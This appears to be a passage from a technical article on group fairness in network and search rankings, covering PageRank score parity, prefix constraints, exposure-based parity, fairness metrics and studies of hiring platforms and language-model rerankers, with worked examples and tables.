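Kariotakis and Konar say that the political philosopher John Rawls inspired this constraint. Rawls argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged. A minimum score is a loose version of that idea, since it guarantees a chosen level without making the worst-off as well off as possible.

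In two sets of experiments, they measured how much the correction changed the scores. The first set had no group targets and protected everyone in one group with a minimum score. The total variation was zero until the minimum rose above the group's lowest original score. With uniform restarts, every score is already at least γ/n, so a minimum up to that value changes nothing.

The second set combined a minimum with group targets from 0.3 to 0.9. The total variation was well above zero even for post-processing, which sets the bound, and FairRARI came close to that bound. In some cases, including the German-language Twitch network with two groups, FairRARI still had a lower total variation than the older methods, which had to meet only the group totals.

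The choice of protected members in these tests is odd for a constraint motivated by Rawlsian ideas. Kariotakis and Konar protected the 1% of the first group with the most links, and set the minimum so that these members together held at least a quarter of the network's total score. Much of the measured loss may come from that guarantee to the best-connected members. A small minimum for everyone, like the 0.03 in the example, would probably cause much less loss, but they did not test such a minimum together with group targets.

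## What equal score shares do to the order of a ranking

The corrections so far target group totals, but many people who use a ranking see only the order. Here are two rankings of ten people, four of them in the red group. The red group has 0.40 of the score in both, so both meet parity exactly.

| Place | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue, 0.20 | Red, 0.37 |
| 2 | Blue, 0.16 | Blue, 0.10 |
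| 3 | Blue, 0.12 | Blue, 0.10 |
| 4 | Red, 0.10 | Blue, 0.10 |
| 5 | Red, 0.10 | Blue, 0.10 |
| 6 | Red, 0.10 | Blue, 0.10 |
| 7 | Red, 0.10 | Blue, 0.10 |
| 8 | Blue, 0.06 | Red, 0.01 |
| 9 | Blue, 0.04 | Red, 0.01 |
| 10 | Blue, 0.02 | Red, 0.01 |

An employer who interviews the top three candidates meets no red candidates in case A. In case B, one red candidate gets an interview, but the other three red candidates are at the bottom of the list.

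Parity does rule out some orders. Let s(j) be the score in place j. Among the first j places, let F_R(j) be the fraction of all red members who appear there, and F_B(j) the same fraction for blue members. Then

red mean − blue mean = Σ (s(j) − s(j+1)) × (F_R(j) − F_B(j)), summed over j = 1, …, n − 1

This holds because a person's score is the lowest score on the list plus all the gaps between neighbouring scores from that person down. The gap just below place j is therefore part of the score of everyone in the first j places.

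Under parity the left side is zero, so if the red group is behind in some prefixes (the first j places, for any j), it must be ahead in others. The gaps in score determine how much each prefix counts. In case A, the top three gaps contribute −0.03 and the later ones +0.03. In case B, the single gap below first place contributes +0.0675, enough to offset the red group's low placement in the rest of the list.

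If all scores are different, parity is impossible when one group is never ahead in any prefix of the ranking, as with red in the order blue, red, blue, red. Any order in which each group is ahead in at least one prefix can meet parity with suitable scores.

### The first woman in DBLP

Women make up 17% of authors in the DBLP co-authorship network and receive 16% of the score, so their shares almost match. Yet Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues report that the highest-ranked woman is in 22nd place. If rank were unrelated to gender, the chance that the top 21 would all be men would be only about 2% (0.83²¹).

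At least four of the seven authors after those 21 men are women, so women have at least 14% of the first 28 places. A reader who sees only the top 20 would get a very different impression of the ranking from one who sees the top 30.

Enforcing parity would probably change little at the top of the ranking, since it requires moving only about 0.01 of the score. The smallest possible correction would raise each woman's score by about 6% of an average author's score, and the author in 22nd place out of 13,015 probably has many times the average.

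Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues set a higher target of 0.3 and compared the top ten under FSPR, which moves the restarts, and the neighbourhood version of LFPR, in which every author divides their score between the groups in the target proportion. Women are in bold, and the numbers in brackets give each author's original rank.

| Place | Ordinary PageRank | FSPR | LFPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C. Faloutsos | C. Faloutsos (1) | C. Faloutsos (1) |
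| 2 | G. Weikum | G. Weikum (2) | G. Weikum (2) |
| 3 | P. S. Yu | P. S. Yu (3) | **J. Widom** (38) |
| 4 | M. Stonebraker | M. Stonebraker (4) | M. Stonebraker (4) |
| 5 | M. J. Franklin | M. J. Franklin (5) | P. S. Yu (3) |
| 6 | H. Garcia-Molina | H. Garcia-Molina (6) | **S. T. Dumais** (28) |
| 7 | D. Kossmann | D. Kossmann (7) | **M. Lalmas** (27) |
| 8 | W. Lehner | **E. A. Rundensteiner** (22) | P. Serdyukov (17) |
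| 9 | M. J. Carey | R. Agrawal (11) | **E. Bertino** (25) |
| 10 | M. de Rijke | W. Lehner (8) | **E. A. Rundensteiner** (22) |

Women's share of the score almost doubles, to 0.3, under both algorithms. But the number of women in the top ten rises from zero to one under FSPR and to five under LFPR. These lists are 10% and 50% women, so neither matches the target.

FSPR keeps scores as close as possible to the original ones, so the first seven places don't change. When Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues drew the network with a target of 0.5, FSPR sent many restarts to a few authors at the edge of the network. These authors can gain a lot of score without coming near the top ten. LFPR has a stronger effect on women who work mostly with men, because a man's only female co-author receives 30% of his score.

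### Measuring the top of a list

The simplest measure is the top-k share, the fraction of the first k places that a group holds. It weights those places equally and ignores the scores.

Kariotakis and Konar use a measure that includes the scores, which they call φ-Precision:

φ-Precision@x = (score of the group's members in the top x%) / (score of everyone in the top x%)

They describe it as a score-weighted version of Skew, a measure from research on LinkedIn's job-candidate search. Here are both measures for the red group in the two cases, where the parity value is 0.40.

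| | A: share of places | A: φ-Precision | B: share of places | B: φ-Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Top 5 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Top 7 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| All 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the top seven of case B, φ-Precision is almost at the parity value although only one of the seven people is red.

When x is 100%, φ-Precision is the group's total, so every method that meets its target gets the right value. Kariotakis and Konar found that with FairRARI, their own method, φ-Precision generally stayed close to the target throughout the list. With FSPR and LFPR, it was often far above or below the target near the top and settled only much further down.

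This is good evidence that FairRARI spreads a group's score more evenly along the ranking, but weaker evidence about the places its members get, as case B shows. Kariotakis and Konar chose the measure because all these methods adjust scores and none adjusts the order directly.

### Minorities in the top ranks

Espín-Noboa and colleagues studied places in the ranking instead of score totals. They simulated directed networks of 2,000 nodes with about 6,000 links. Each new link starts at a node chosen according to its activity. The chance that the link ends at a given node is proportional to that node's number of incoming links multiplied by a homophily value between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no preference. They varied the minority's size from 10% to 50% and each group's homophily separately, and ran every combination ten times.

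For each network, they compared the minority's share of the top k ranks with its share of the population at many values of k, and averaged the differences. They called a ranking fair if the average was within 0.05 of zero. When the minority made up 10% of the population, it was under-represented if the majority's homophily was at least 0.7 and at least as high as the minority's own. When the majority preferred to link to the minority, the minority was usually over-represented.

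In simulations by Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues under similar conditions, with strong homophily in both groups, the groups' total scores were close to parity. The two teams used different growth models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that homophily can lower a minority's positions in the ranking while hardly changing its total score.

A longer shortlist often did not help the minority. When the majority's homophily was 0.7 or more and the minority's was 0.1, a minority that was under-represented in the top 5% was still under-represented in the top 80%. DBLP looks different, since lengthening the shortlist from 21 places to 28 adds at least four women. Its weak gender homophily may be part of the reason.

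Homophily mattered much more than group size. In a statistical model that predicted the average difference, the majority's homophily accounted for 61% of the predictive importance, the minority's for 31%, and the minority's size for 8%. When nodes preferred popular targets regardless of group, the scores were unequal but both groups were fairly represented.

The team also examined four real networks: physics citations, retweets, political blogs and Wikipedia pages about US politicians. A model with only the preference for popular targets best matched the rankings in the citation and retweet networks. Matching the rankings in the blog and Wikipedia networks also required homophily.

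The average difference is a lenient measure. A minority of 10% with an average shortfall of 0.05 gets only half of its proportional share of places, yet the ranking still counts as fair. Surpluses can also cancel shortfalls. Averaged over all ten cut-offs, the difference for the red group is −0.09 in case A and −0.04 in case B, so case B would pass. Espín-Noboa and colleagues acknowledge this but suggest that such a ranking is arguably still fair, because it favours each group at some point. That is hard to accept in case B, which puts three red people at the bottom.

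Kariotakis and Konar also cite *Fairness Rising from the Ranks* (2024), by Stoica, Litvak and Chaintreau, which examines PageRank and the related algorithm HITS in homophilic networks. They count it among the studies showing that groups can receive unequal PageRank scores even when the groups are the same size or homophily is only moderate.

### How a small preference empties the top

In *Minority Representation in Network Rankings*, Shen, MacDonald and Kolaczyk (2025) derive how a minority's share of the top k depends on who links to whom. They rank people by number of links, which PageRank roughly follows in undirected networks. In their simplest model, the probability that two people link depends only on whether they belong to the same group.

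Random variation in people's numbers of links grows like √n, while a difference of δ between the two probabilities creates a gap between the group averages that grows like δn. In a large network, the groups therefore share the top places in proportion to their sizes if δ is much smaller than 1/√n. If δ is somewhat larger than 1/√n and both groups have the same preference for their own members, the majority takes almost all of the top places.

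Suppose a network has 2,000 red and 8,000 blue people, and each pair links with probability 0.11 if they are in the same group and 0.10 if they are not. A red person has 1,020 links on average and a blue person 1,080, with a standard deviation of about 30 in each group. Only about 2 of the 1,000 best-connected people would be red, compared with 200 under proportional representation. But the red group has 19.1% of all link ends, so it gets 19.1% of the PageRank score when the walker never restarts, which is within one percentage point of the 20% needed for parity.

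Enforcing parity in this network would greatly change the top of the list. With the smallest possible correction, about 190 of the top 1,000 would be red. This works because the scores have almost the same spread in both groups. In cases A and B, the spreads are very different, so equal averages do not give the groups equal chances of a high place.

Shen and colleagues tried their method on contact diaries from a high school in Marseille, in which students wrote down whom they had met. They ranked 83 students, 37 of them female, by how many others had named each one. Only one of the top ten was female.

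Diaries are unreliable because people forget contacts. If one student named another who did not name them back, somebody presumably forgot, so these mismatches can be used to estimate how often people forget. Female students forgot an estimated 39% of their contacts with male students, and male students forgot an estimated 53% of theirs with female students (p = 0.021 for the difference).

They then estimated the share of female students each prefix would have had without the forgetting. They built the corrected ranking one place at a time, adding the best remaining student of whichever gender brought the share closest to that estimate. The new top ten had four female students.

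This correction removes an estimated error in the data and does not impose parity. If female students really had fewer contacts, they would still have fewer of the top places. In simulations where the groups really differed and nobody forgot anything, forcing the groups to have proportional shares of places made the ranking less accurate.

The school result comes from one small group, and the selection of students may have affected it. Shen and colleagues left out two biology classes where students had more contact across genders, so that the remaining classes followed a similar pattern. The original study also collected data from wearable sensors, which could be used to check the corrected order.

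### Rules for every prefix

Some methods constrain the order itself. *FA\*IR* (2017) describes an algorithm that requires a minimum proportion p of protected candidates in every prefix of the list. Exact proportions are impossible in short prefixes, so the algorithm uses a statistical test. A prefix fails if random selection, with probability p of a protected candidate in each place, would rarely produce so few protected candidates.

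For DBLP with p = 0.17 and a significance level of 0.1, the first woman has to appear by 13th place, because 0.83¹³ is about 0.09. Ordinary PageRank puts her in 22nd. With p = 0.3, she has to appear by 7th place. LFPR's list passes this test. FSPR's list gives women exactly 0.3 of the score, but it fails because its first woman is in 8th place.

The algorithm lowers its initial significance level because a fair list that goes through many tests will probably fail one by chance. The lower level loosens the requirements, so FSPR's list might pass.

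To build a list, the algorithm sorts protected and other candidates into two queues by their qualifications. It fills each place with the best remaining candidate overall, unless the minimum requires a protected one. We can see the effect on the ten people with a simpler minimum, 40% of every prefix rounded down:

- In case A, one red person moves up from fourth place to third, ahead of a blue person whose score is 0.02 higher.
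- In case B, two red people with scores of 0.01 move up from the bottom three to fifth and eighth place, ahead of blue people with scores of 0.10.

The minimum applies at every cut-off, so the red group keeps its places whether an employer interviews three people or eight. A score total can't guarantee this. However, the rule sets no maximum and doesn't change the scores. According to *FA\*IR*, the algorithm always succeeds if each group has at least as many candidates as the list has places. With fewer candidates, the top of the list will meet the requirement, but the lower part may not.

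In *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, Yang and Stoyanovich also look at prefixes, but they mainly propose measures, not a rule that each prefix must pass. They compare the protected group's share of the whole list with its share of the top 10, top 20, top 30 and so on, and combine the differences into a weighted average in which earlier prefixes count more. A ranking can therefore get a good overall result even if the two shares differ a lot in one prefix. The order within the top 10 also has no effect on the result, which is the same whether two protected candidates are first and second or ninth and tenth.

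Newer work applies such requirements to combining several rankings, for example from different interviewers. *Fairness in Aggregation* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm that finds the best fair top-k list for a set of rankings. For a full list, it guarantees a result at most twice as far from the input rankings as the best fair one. The previous guarantee was three times as far, and there was no explicit guarantee for the top k.

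### When the total matters by itself

Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues constrained the scores and left rules about rank for future work. Their choice makes sense when a program, rather than a reader, uses the result. They note that PageRank scores also serve as inputs to programs such as classifiers and search engines.

Whether parity holds after the next step depends on what the other program does with the scores. If it multiplies each score by a constant and adds the result to something else, parity makes the average contribution the same for both groups. Average revenue is also the same for both groups if a website divides advertising revenue in proportion to the scores. The red group would get 40% of the money in both case A and case B.

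A cut-off breaks this link. A program that selects everyone with a score above 0.15 selects two blue people in case A and one red person in case B. Search engines often add PageRank to other signals and then sort the results. Parity then equalises PageRank's average contribution across groups, but the groups' positions in the order that users see may still differ.

Kariotakis and Konar warn that later programs may drop members with scores of zero from consideration, even when their group's total is exactly on target.

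## Sharing exposure in a ranked list by group size

Prefix rules count places, while another approach weights each place by the attention it attracts and adds up the weights. The total is also fixed under this approach, because each place attracts the same attention whoever holds it, so a group can gain attention only by taking better places from another group.

### Position weights

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, give place j the weight

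v(j) = 1/log₂(1 + j)

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.000 | 0.631 | 0.500 | 0.431 | 0.387 | 0.356 | 0.289 | 0.150 |

Each place in the list has a weight, which represents the fraction of readers who look at that place. An entry's exposure is the weight of its place. If a website varies the order from one search to the next, the entry's exposure is the average weight over the places where it may appear.

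The formula comes from discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a standard measure of search quality that sums each result's relevance multiplied by the weight of its place. The formula is a convention, and a website could estimate its own weights by experiment. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2020) lists several alternatives. In one, readers stop after each entry with a fixed probability. If that probability is one half, tenth place has 0.2% of the weight of first place, compared with 29% under the logarithmic formula.

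The logarithmic weights fall so slowly that the top ten places in a list of 1,000 hold less than 4% of the total exposure. Groups could therefore have equal exposure over the whole list but very unequal exposure among the ten entries an employer reads. In *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object to whole-list measures for this reason and propose one that covers only the top K places.

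### Equal means and proportional shares

The parity constraint of Singh and Joachims requires both groups to have the same mean exposure:

(total exposure of red) / n_R = (total exposure of blue) / n_B

When all groups have the same mean exposure, each group's share of the total exposure is proportional to its size, as with PageRank scores. *Fairness for Robust Learning to Rank* (Memarrast, Fathony and colleagues, 2021) applies the same constraint to any number of groups.

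Parity in scores does not imply parity in exposure. In both earlier rankings of ten people, the four red members have 40% of the total score. Their share of exposure is 33% in case A, where they hold places four to seven, and 42% in case B, where they hold first place and the last three.

### Six applicants for one job

Singh and Joachims illustrate the problem with three men and three women who apply for a software engineering job. The men's relevances are 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the women's are 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A relevance of 0.77 means 77% of the employers who run the search would find that applicant relevant. The average gap between the groups is only 0.03, and they note that prejudice among 3% of employers could produce it.

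Sorting by relevance puts all the men first:

- The men's exposure is 1 + 0.631 + 0.500 = 2.131, a mean of 0.710.
- The women's exposure is 0.431 + 0.387 + 0.356 = 1.174, a mean of 0.391.

The women get 1.174 of the total exposure of 3.305, or 35.5%. Singh and Joachims write that the women get "30% less exposure", but by these weights they get 45% less than the men (1.174/2.131 = 0.55). The 30% may come from comparing the women's exposure with an equal share, since 1.174 is 29% less than half of the total.

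No single ordering gives the women exactly 50% of the exposure, because whichever group holds first place has at least 1 + 0.387 + 0.356 = 1.743, or 52.7%, even if its other two members are last. But a website can alternate between orderings. In the table below, M and W stand for men and women, the members of each group are in order of relevance, and utility is the DCG.

| Ordering | Women's share of exposure | Utility |
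|---|---|---|
| M M M W W W | 35.5% | 2.581 |
| M W M W M W | 42.9% | 2.577 |
| W M W M W M | 57.1% | 2.563 |
| Last two, half the time each | 50.0% | 2.570 |

The mix reaches parity and lowers utility by 0.011, or about 0.4%. Parity holds for any choice of weights because women hold every place half the time.

A mix of orderings is most clearly needed in short lists. If four of ten people belong to the red group, a single ordering that places them second, third, fifth and ninth gives them 40.03% of the exposure.

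### Finding the best mix

Six people can be ranked in 720 orders and ten in more than 3.6 million, so a program can't try every mix of orderings. Singh and Joachims instead use a table X, where X[i,j] is the probability that entry i appears in place j. Each row must add up to 1 because every entry has to appear somewhere, and each column must add up to 1 because every place holds one entry. Mathematicians call such a table doubly stochastic.

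If u(i) is the relevance of entry i, the problem is to

maximise Σ u(i)X[i,j]v(j), summed over all i and j

subject to the row and column sums, no negative probabilities, and parity:

Σ f(i)X[i,j]v(j) = 0, where f(i) is 1/n_R for red entries and −1/n_B for blue ones

Both the objective and the constraints are linear in X, which makes this a linear programme, and standard solvers can find the best answer efficiently. For the six applicants, this table is optimal:

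| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 0.80 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman, 0.77 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Man, 0.79 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Woman, 0.76 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Man, 0.78 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Woman, 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

A website has to show people in a definite order, so the program must turn the table of probabilities back into orderings. Birkhoff and von Neumann proved that this is always possible. The program picks one nonzero cell in each row and column, which defines an ordering. It gives that ordering a probability equal to the smallest of the chosen cells, subtracts this amount from each of them, and repeats until every cell is zero. A table for N people needs at most (N − 1)² + 1 orderings, which is 26 for six people. With two groups, parity adds only one equation, so there is always an optimal solution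 that needs at most two orderings.

For the job applicants, Singh and Joachims report that parity lowered the DCG from 3.8193 to 3.8031, again about 0.4%. (The figures are higher than those above because the experiment used natural logarithms and slightly higher relevances.) Their solution mixed two orderings.

They also ranked 25 news articles from two sources. Without the constraint, the highest article from the second source was in fifth place. With the constraint, an article from that source came first or second, and the rest of the order was almost fixed.

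Utility falls only slightly in the job example because the applicants are almost equally relevant. Singh and Joachims also consider women with relevances of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 alongside men at about 0.8. The fair mix is the same because the constraint ignores relevance, but utility now falls by about 21%. The loss is larger still if the only relevant entry in a list of 1,000 is also the only member of its group. Parity then reduces that entry's average exposure from 1 to 0.12.

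The constraint doesn't depend on relevance, so errors in estimating relevance can't break parity between the groups, though they can put the wrong people first within a group.

Memarrast and colleagues build the constraint into the training of the ranking model instead of correcting a finished ranking. Within each group, they give more weight to the exposure of entries with higher predicted relevance. The constraint therefore applies to a weighted average, and a group's unweighted share of exposure may not be proportional to its size. They report better utility than earlier methods at high levels of fairness.

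### What one reader sees

The guarantee holds on average over many draws. An employer who searches once sees a list that gives the women either 42.9% or 57.1% of the exposure. After 100 independent draws, the average is typically within a percentage point of 50%. But if only four employers search for this kind of applicant, there is a one in eight chance that all four see the same list.

Singh and Joachims suggest tying the random draw to the user's identity, so that the same person always gets the same order for the same query. This avoids confusing users, but an employer whose list has a man on top will still see him there when they repeat the search.

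The way the programme splits the table into lists also matters. The table above can produce the two alternating lists, but it can also produce W M M W M W and M W W M W M, which have the same average exposure and utility. In each of these lists, the women's share is 54.1% or 45.9%, which is closer to parity than in the alternating lists. The linear programme does not distinguish between the two pairs, so a website for which single searches matter would have to add a rule for choosing between them.

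Averaging over different searches is riskier. Raj and Ekstrand describe measures that average exposure over all the requests a system receives. A recruitment site could do well on such a measure by putting women first for badly paid jobs and men first for well-paid ones.

### Difference, ratio or distance

*hyperFA*IR* (2025) sorts measures of fairness in rankings into four families: prefix, exposure, pairwise and probabilistic. Exposure parity itself can be measured in at least three ways:

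- The difference is the red group's mean exposure minus the blue group's, and parity is 0.
- The ratio is the red mean divided by the blue mean, and parity is 1.
- Attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF) compares the groups' shares of exposure with target shares, which can be the group sizes. One common version is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, so parity is 1.

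In *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2023), Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues tested eleven measures against thirteen formal properties. They found that the highest and lowest possible values of most measures, including all three above, depend on the length of the list and the sizes of the groups. The table shows this for three lists with the red group entirely at the bottom, the worst possible order for that group. It also includes a pairwise measure, which takes every pair of one red and one blue person and subtracts the fraction in which the blue person ranks higher from the fraction in which the red person does.

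| | 3 red of 6 | 10 red of 100 | 90 red of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | −0.32 | −0.06 | −0.27 |
| Ratio | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| AWRF (logarithms to base 2) | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| Pairwise | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With ten red people out of 100, a difference of −0.06 and an AWRF of 0.998 look almost perfect, even though no ranking could treat the red group worse. Schumacher and colleagues warn that such measures may hide discrimination against small minorities. The pairwise measure gives the same value in all three cases, but it counts a swap at the bottom of the list as much as one at the top.

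The difference did best of the three on the formal tests. It always lies between −1 and 1, its sign shows which group is disadvantaged, and it averages 0 over random orders. The ratio averages about 1.11 over the two possible orders of one red and one blue person, although neither has an advantage on average. It also has no upper limit when a list shows only part of a population, and it is undefined if no blue person appears.

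AWRF satisfied only one of the properties that apply to it, a bounded range. Its value is below 1 whichever group is ahead, so it does not show which group is disadvantaged. Raj and Ekstrand still recommend it for single rankings because it works with more than two groups, uncertain group membership and any target. Both assessments seem right, since the sign of a single number can hardly show which of many groups is disadvantaged.

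Raj and Ekstrand also write the parity ratio with group totals instead of means. That version equals 1 when the two groups receive equal total exposure, so it matches parity by group size only if the groups are the same size.

Raj and Ekstrand applied several fairness measures, including some that account for relevance, to four book recommenders and 42 sets of results from academic search systems. The measures often disagreed about which systems were fairer, and pairs that agreed in one experiment often disagreed in another.

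### Exposure and hiring decisions

Exposure is valuable mainly for what it leads to, such as an interview or a job. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) tested this link with 1,079 online participants who acted as employers. Each participant saw three lists, each with seven men and three women from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and ranked their top four choices from each list.

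Participants saw either TaskRabbit's own order, a random order or a "fair" order from Det-Greedy, an algorithm that enforces group proportions in every prefix of the list. Det-Greedy always put the women in second, fourth and sixth place. With the logarithmic weights, they get 31% of the exposure, almost exactly their 30% share of the list. A random order gives them 30% on average, and TaskRabbit's orders gave them between 20% and 23%. So the study comes close to testing exposure parity, although its designers chose a prefix rule.

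The table shows the percentage of women among the workers chosen.

| Job | First choice: TaskRabbit | Random | Fair | All four choices: TaskRabbit | Random | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3 | 22.0 | 27.7 | 23.3 | 27.3 | 28.5 |
| Event staffing | 15.6 | 22.3 | 28.7 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| Shopping | 20.7 | 24.5 | 27.8 | 28.5 | 31.3 | 32.9 |

The fair order brought women's share of first choices close to 30%, almost tripling it for moving assistance. It had much less effect on women's share of all four choices combined. All ten workers were on one page and participants had to choose four, so a low position probably mattered less by the fourth choice.

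The random and fair orders gave women nearly the same average exposure, but women received fewer first choices under the random order. Chance may explain part of the difference, since each percentage comes from only about 180 participants. Average exposure may also be too crude to predict first choices.

The averages combine three groups of workers with very different results. For moving assistance under the fair order, women had the same exposure in all three groups. They received 61% of first choices in the group where their reviews and reliability compared well with the men's, but only 12% where most of the men had completed far more tasks, and 9% where no woman had completed any tasks.

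Sühr and colleagues also swapped the genders, giving three men the women's profiles and places. Equal exposure and identical records did not guarantee equal results. Under the fair order, the men received 31% of all choices for moving assistance, compared with 28.5% for the women. They received a smaller share than the women for event staffing (28% compared with 32%) and shopping (29% compared with 33%).

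The participants were not real employers. Sühr and colleagues also chose lists where most of the women were near the bottom, and lists that already ranked women higher would leave less room for improvement.

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, using data on 58,765 jobs and about 1.3 million contacts with candidates. They measured how often qualified women and men were selected, not how much exposure each group received. Recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the algorithm's recommendations, and the fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then did their own search.

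This suggests that what recruiters do after they see a ranking can matter as much as the ranking. But the recruiters chose which jobs to use the recommendations for, so those jobs may have differed from the rest in other ways. Jobindex also doesn't know who was eventually hired. The recruiters looked at an average of about 106 CVs per job, far more than the ten in the TaskRabbit study, so the same position weights are unlikely to suit both.

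### Rankings by language models

Language models now produce many rankings, and a small change in wording can alter who appears at the top. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, from November 2026, compares how embedding models rank results for feminine and masculine versions of the same text. These models turn texts into lists of numbers and rank them by similarity. With one model, the top ten results for the two French versions had only about three in common, and with a smaller model they had none.

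A change in ranking does not always favour one gender overall. Another model moved French entries by an average of 162 places but showed almost no preference for either gender. An exposure measure for the two groups could therefore look good even if individuals' positions depended heavily on grammatical gender.

*Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (Samuel, Van Durme and Yang, 2026) tests six rerankers, which are models that reorder the results of an initial search. Three of them write out reasoning before judging a result. The rerankers greatly changed the relevance of the top ten Wikipedia articles, but AWRF stayed between 0.33 and 0.35 with or without reasoning. Samuel and colleagues conclude that current rerankers preserve the fairness of the ranking they start from.

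That conclusion may be too strong. The target combined world population figures with the groups' shares of relevant articles, so it was not parity by group size. A ten-place list also can't match a target spread over many groups, which may keep AWRF low whatever the order and hide real changes in who gets exposure.

Exposure can also affect what a language model writes. Tikoo (2026), in *Towards FairRAG*, gave OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini five short Wikipedia biographies at a time and asked it to name role models or leading figures in a field. Half of the biographies in the collection were of women, so parity was a 50% share for women. The table compares the standard ranking with one correction that aims for equal numbers of women and men and another that tracks exposure as it fills each place.

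| | Standard | Equal numbers | Exposure tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's share of exposure | 12.5% | 29.2% | 52.3% |
| Women's share of people cited | 13.4% | 35.1% | 63.0% |
| Answers correctly cited from the biographies | 86.5% | 87.5% | 61.0% |

The model's citations followed exposure, and with exposure tracking they went well past parity. Aiming for equal numbers achieved much less, partly because it could put women in the lower places. Under the logarithmic weights, two women in the last two of five places hold 40% of the places but only 28% of the exposure.

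Exposure tracking also made correct citations much less common. Tikoo attributes this to less relevant biographies moving up the list. The study used four question templates and one older model, so it can't show whether every method that reaches exposure parity would have the same effect.

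## What a group total hides

A group's share is the sum of its members' scores, so very different distributions can give the same share. The network of 92 political books is almost at parity, with 46% of the score going to the 47% of books that lean left. But the scores are very different when every restart lands on a single book.

### Balanced totals from one-sided views

Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues computed personalised PageRank for every book. They left out the 0.15 of the score that a book's own side always gets from restarts. For most left-leaning books, 80% to 100% of the remaining score goes to the left, compared with 0% to 20% for most right-leaning books.

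The total is near parity because it is an average of these lopsided views. Let r be the left's share of the books. Let a be the average fraction of the remaining score that goes to the left when the walk restarts at a left-leaning book, and b the same fraction for a right-leaning one. With uniform restarts,

PR(left) = γr + (1 − γ)(ra + (1 − r)b)

This equals r exactly when

(1 − r)b = r(1 − a)

The left side of the equation is the score that reaches the left from walks on the right, and the right side is the score that passes the other way. Parity requires the two amounts to be equal, whatever their size. If we take the middle of each reported range, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the left gets 0.475. Parity would be exact if no links crossed the divide, or if every walk gave the left 47% of its score.

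A bookshop that uses these scores for recommendations could give left-leaning and right-leaning books about equal space across all its customers, yet show hardly any right-leaning books to someone who looks at a left-leaning one.

In the simulated networks, two homophilic groups also had totals near parity while their personalised scores were far from it. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues found only one setting in which the total and all the personalised scores were fair, a network with equal groups and no linking preference. Among the real networks, DBLP comes closest, with fair personalised scores for most authors, but its group total is no nearer to parity than that of the political books network.

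### A loss that counts each group's view

Locally Fair PageRank removes the problem completely, because every node then splits its score in the target proportions. Wang and colleagues consider that too rigid. They propose a milder requirement, group-adapted fairness, which looks at the network once from each group's position. For each group ℓ, they run PageRank with all restarts spread evenly over its members, and then average the squared gaps from the targets:

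L_g = (1/K²) × Σ Σ (total of group k with restarts in group ℓ − φ_k)², summed over all k and ℓ

For the political books, the ordinary fairness loss is about 0.0001. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the left gets 0.915 when restarts are on the left and 0.085 when they are on the right, so the group-adapted loss is about 0.17.

Their algorithm, AdaptGD, adjusts the weights of existing links to reduce the group-adapted loss, as FairGD does for the ordinary loss. It reached the lowest group-adapted loss on four of the five networks tested. Locally Fair PageRank did better on the fifth, the retweet network.

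The new loss still averages over the members of each starting group. If half the left-leaning books led only to other left-leaning books and the other half only to right-leaning ones, the average could look balanced.

The loss also counts the restarts, which Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues set aside. For the loss to be zero on the political books, walks from the left would have to give the left 38% of the score that remains after restarts, and walks from the right would have to give it 55%, so each side would slightly favour the other. A network with no linking preference has a positive loss, which AdaptGD will try to reduce.

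The extra demand can disturb the rankings. The table shows how well the order within groups was preserved, measured by Spearman's coefficient across targets from 0.1 to 0.9. In the last column, each link's weight could change by at most 10% of its value plus 0.1.

| Network | FairGD | AdaptGD | AdaptGD, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIND (news articles) | 0.88 to 1.00 | 0.76 to 0.82 | 0.83 to 0.86 |
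| Blogs | 0.44 to 0.59 | 0.42 to 0.80 | 0.59 to 0.63 |
| Slashdot | 0.22 to 0.25 | 0.21 to 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.31 |

The disruption to the ranking order is clearest on MIND. Its first group starts with 0.26 of the score, so a target of 0.3 requires little change to the totals. FairGD keeps the order almost intact, at 0.998, but AdaptGD drops to 0.797. This is surprising because MIND is barely segregated. Its modularity, which measures how far links stay inside groups beyond chance, is 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the political books. The counted restarts may be the reason, since AdaptGD has to correct for them even where links cross freely between groups.

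The restricted version preserved the order better than FairGD did on the other two networks, so the restriction does not always make the order worse. The near-zero coefficients for the political books, where the one-sidedness is worst, are inconclusive. Kariotakis and Konar leave both AdaptGD and FairGD out of their comparison for the same reason.

### May a node prefer its own side?

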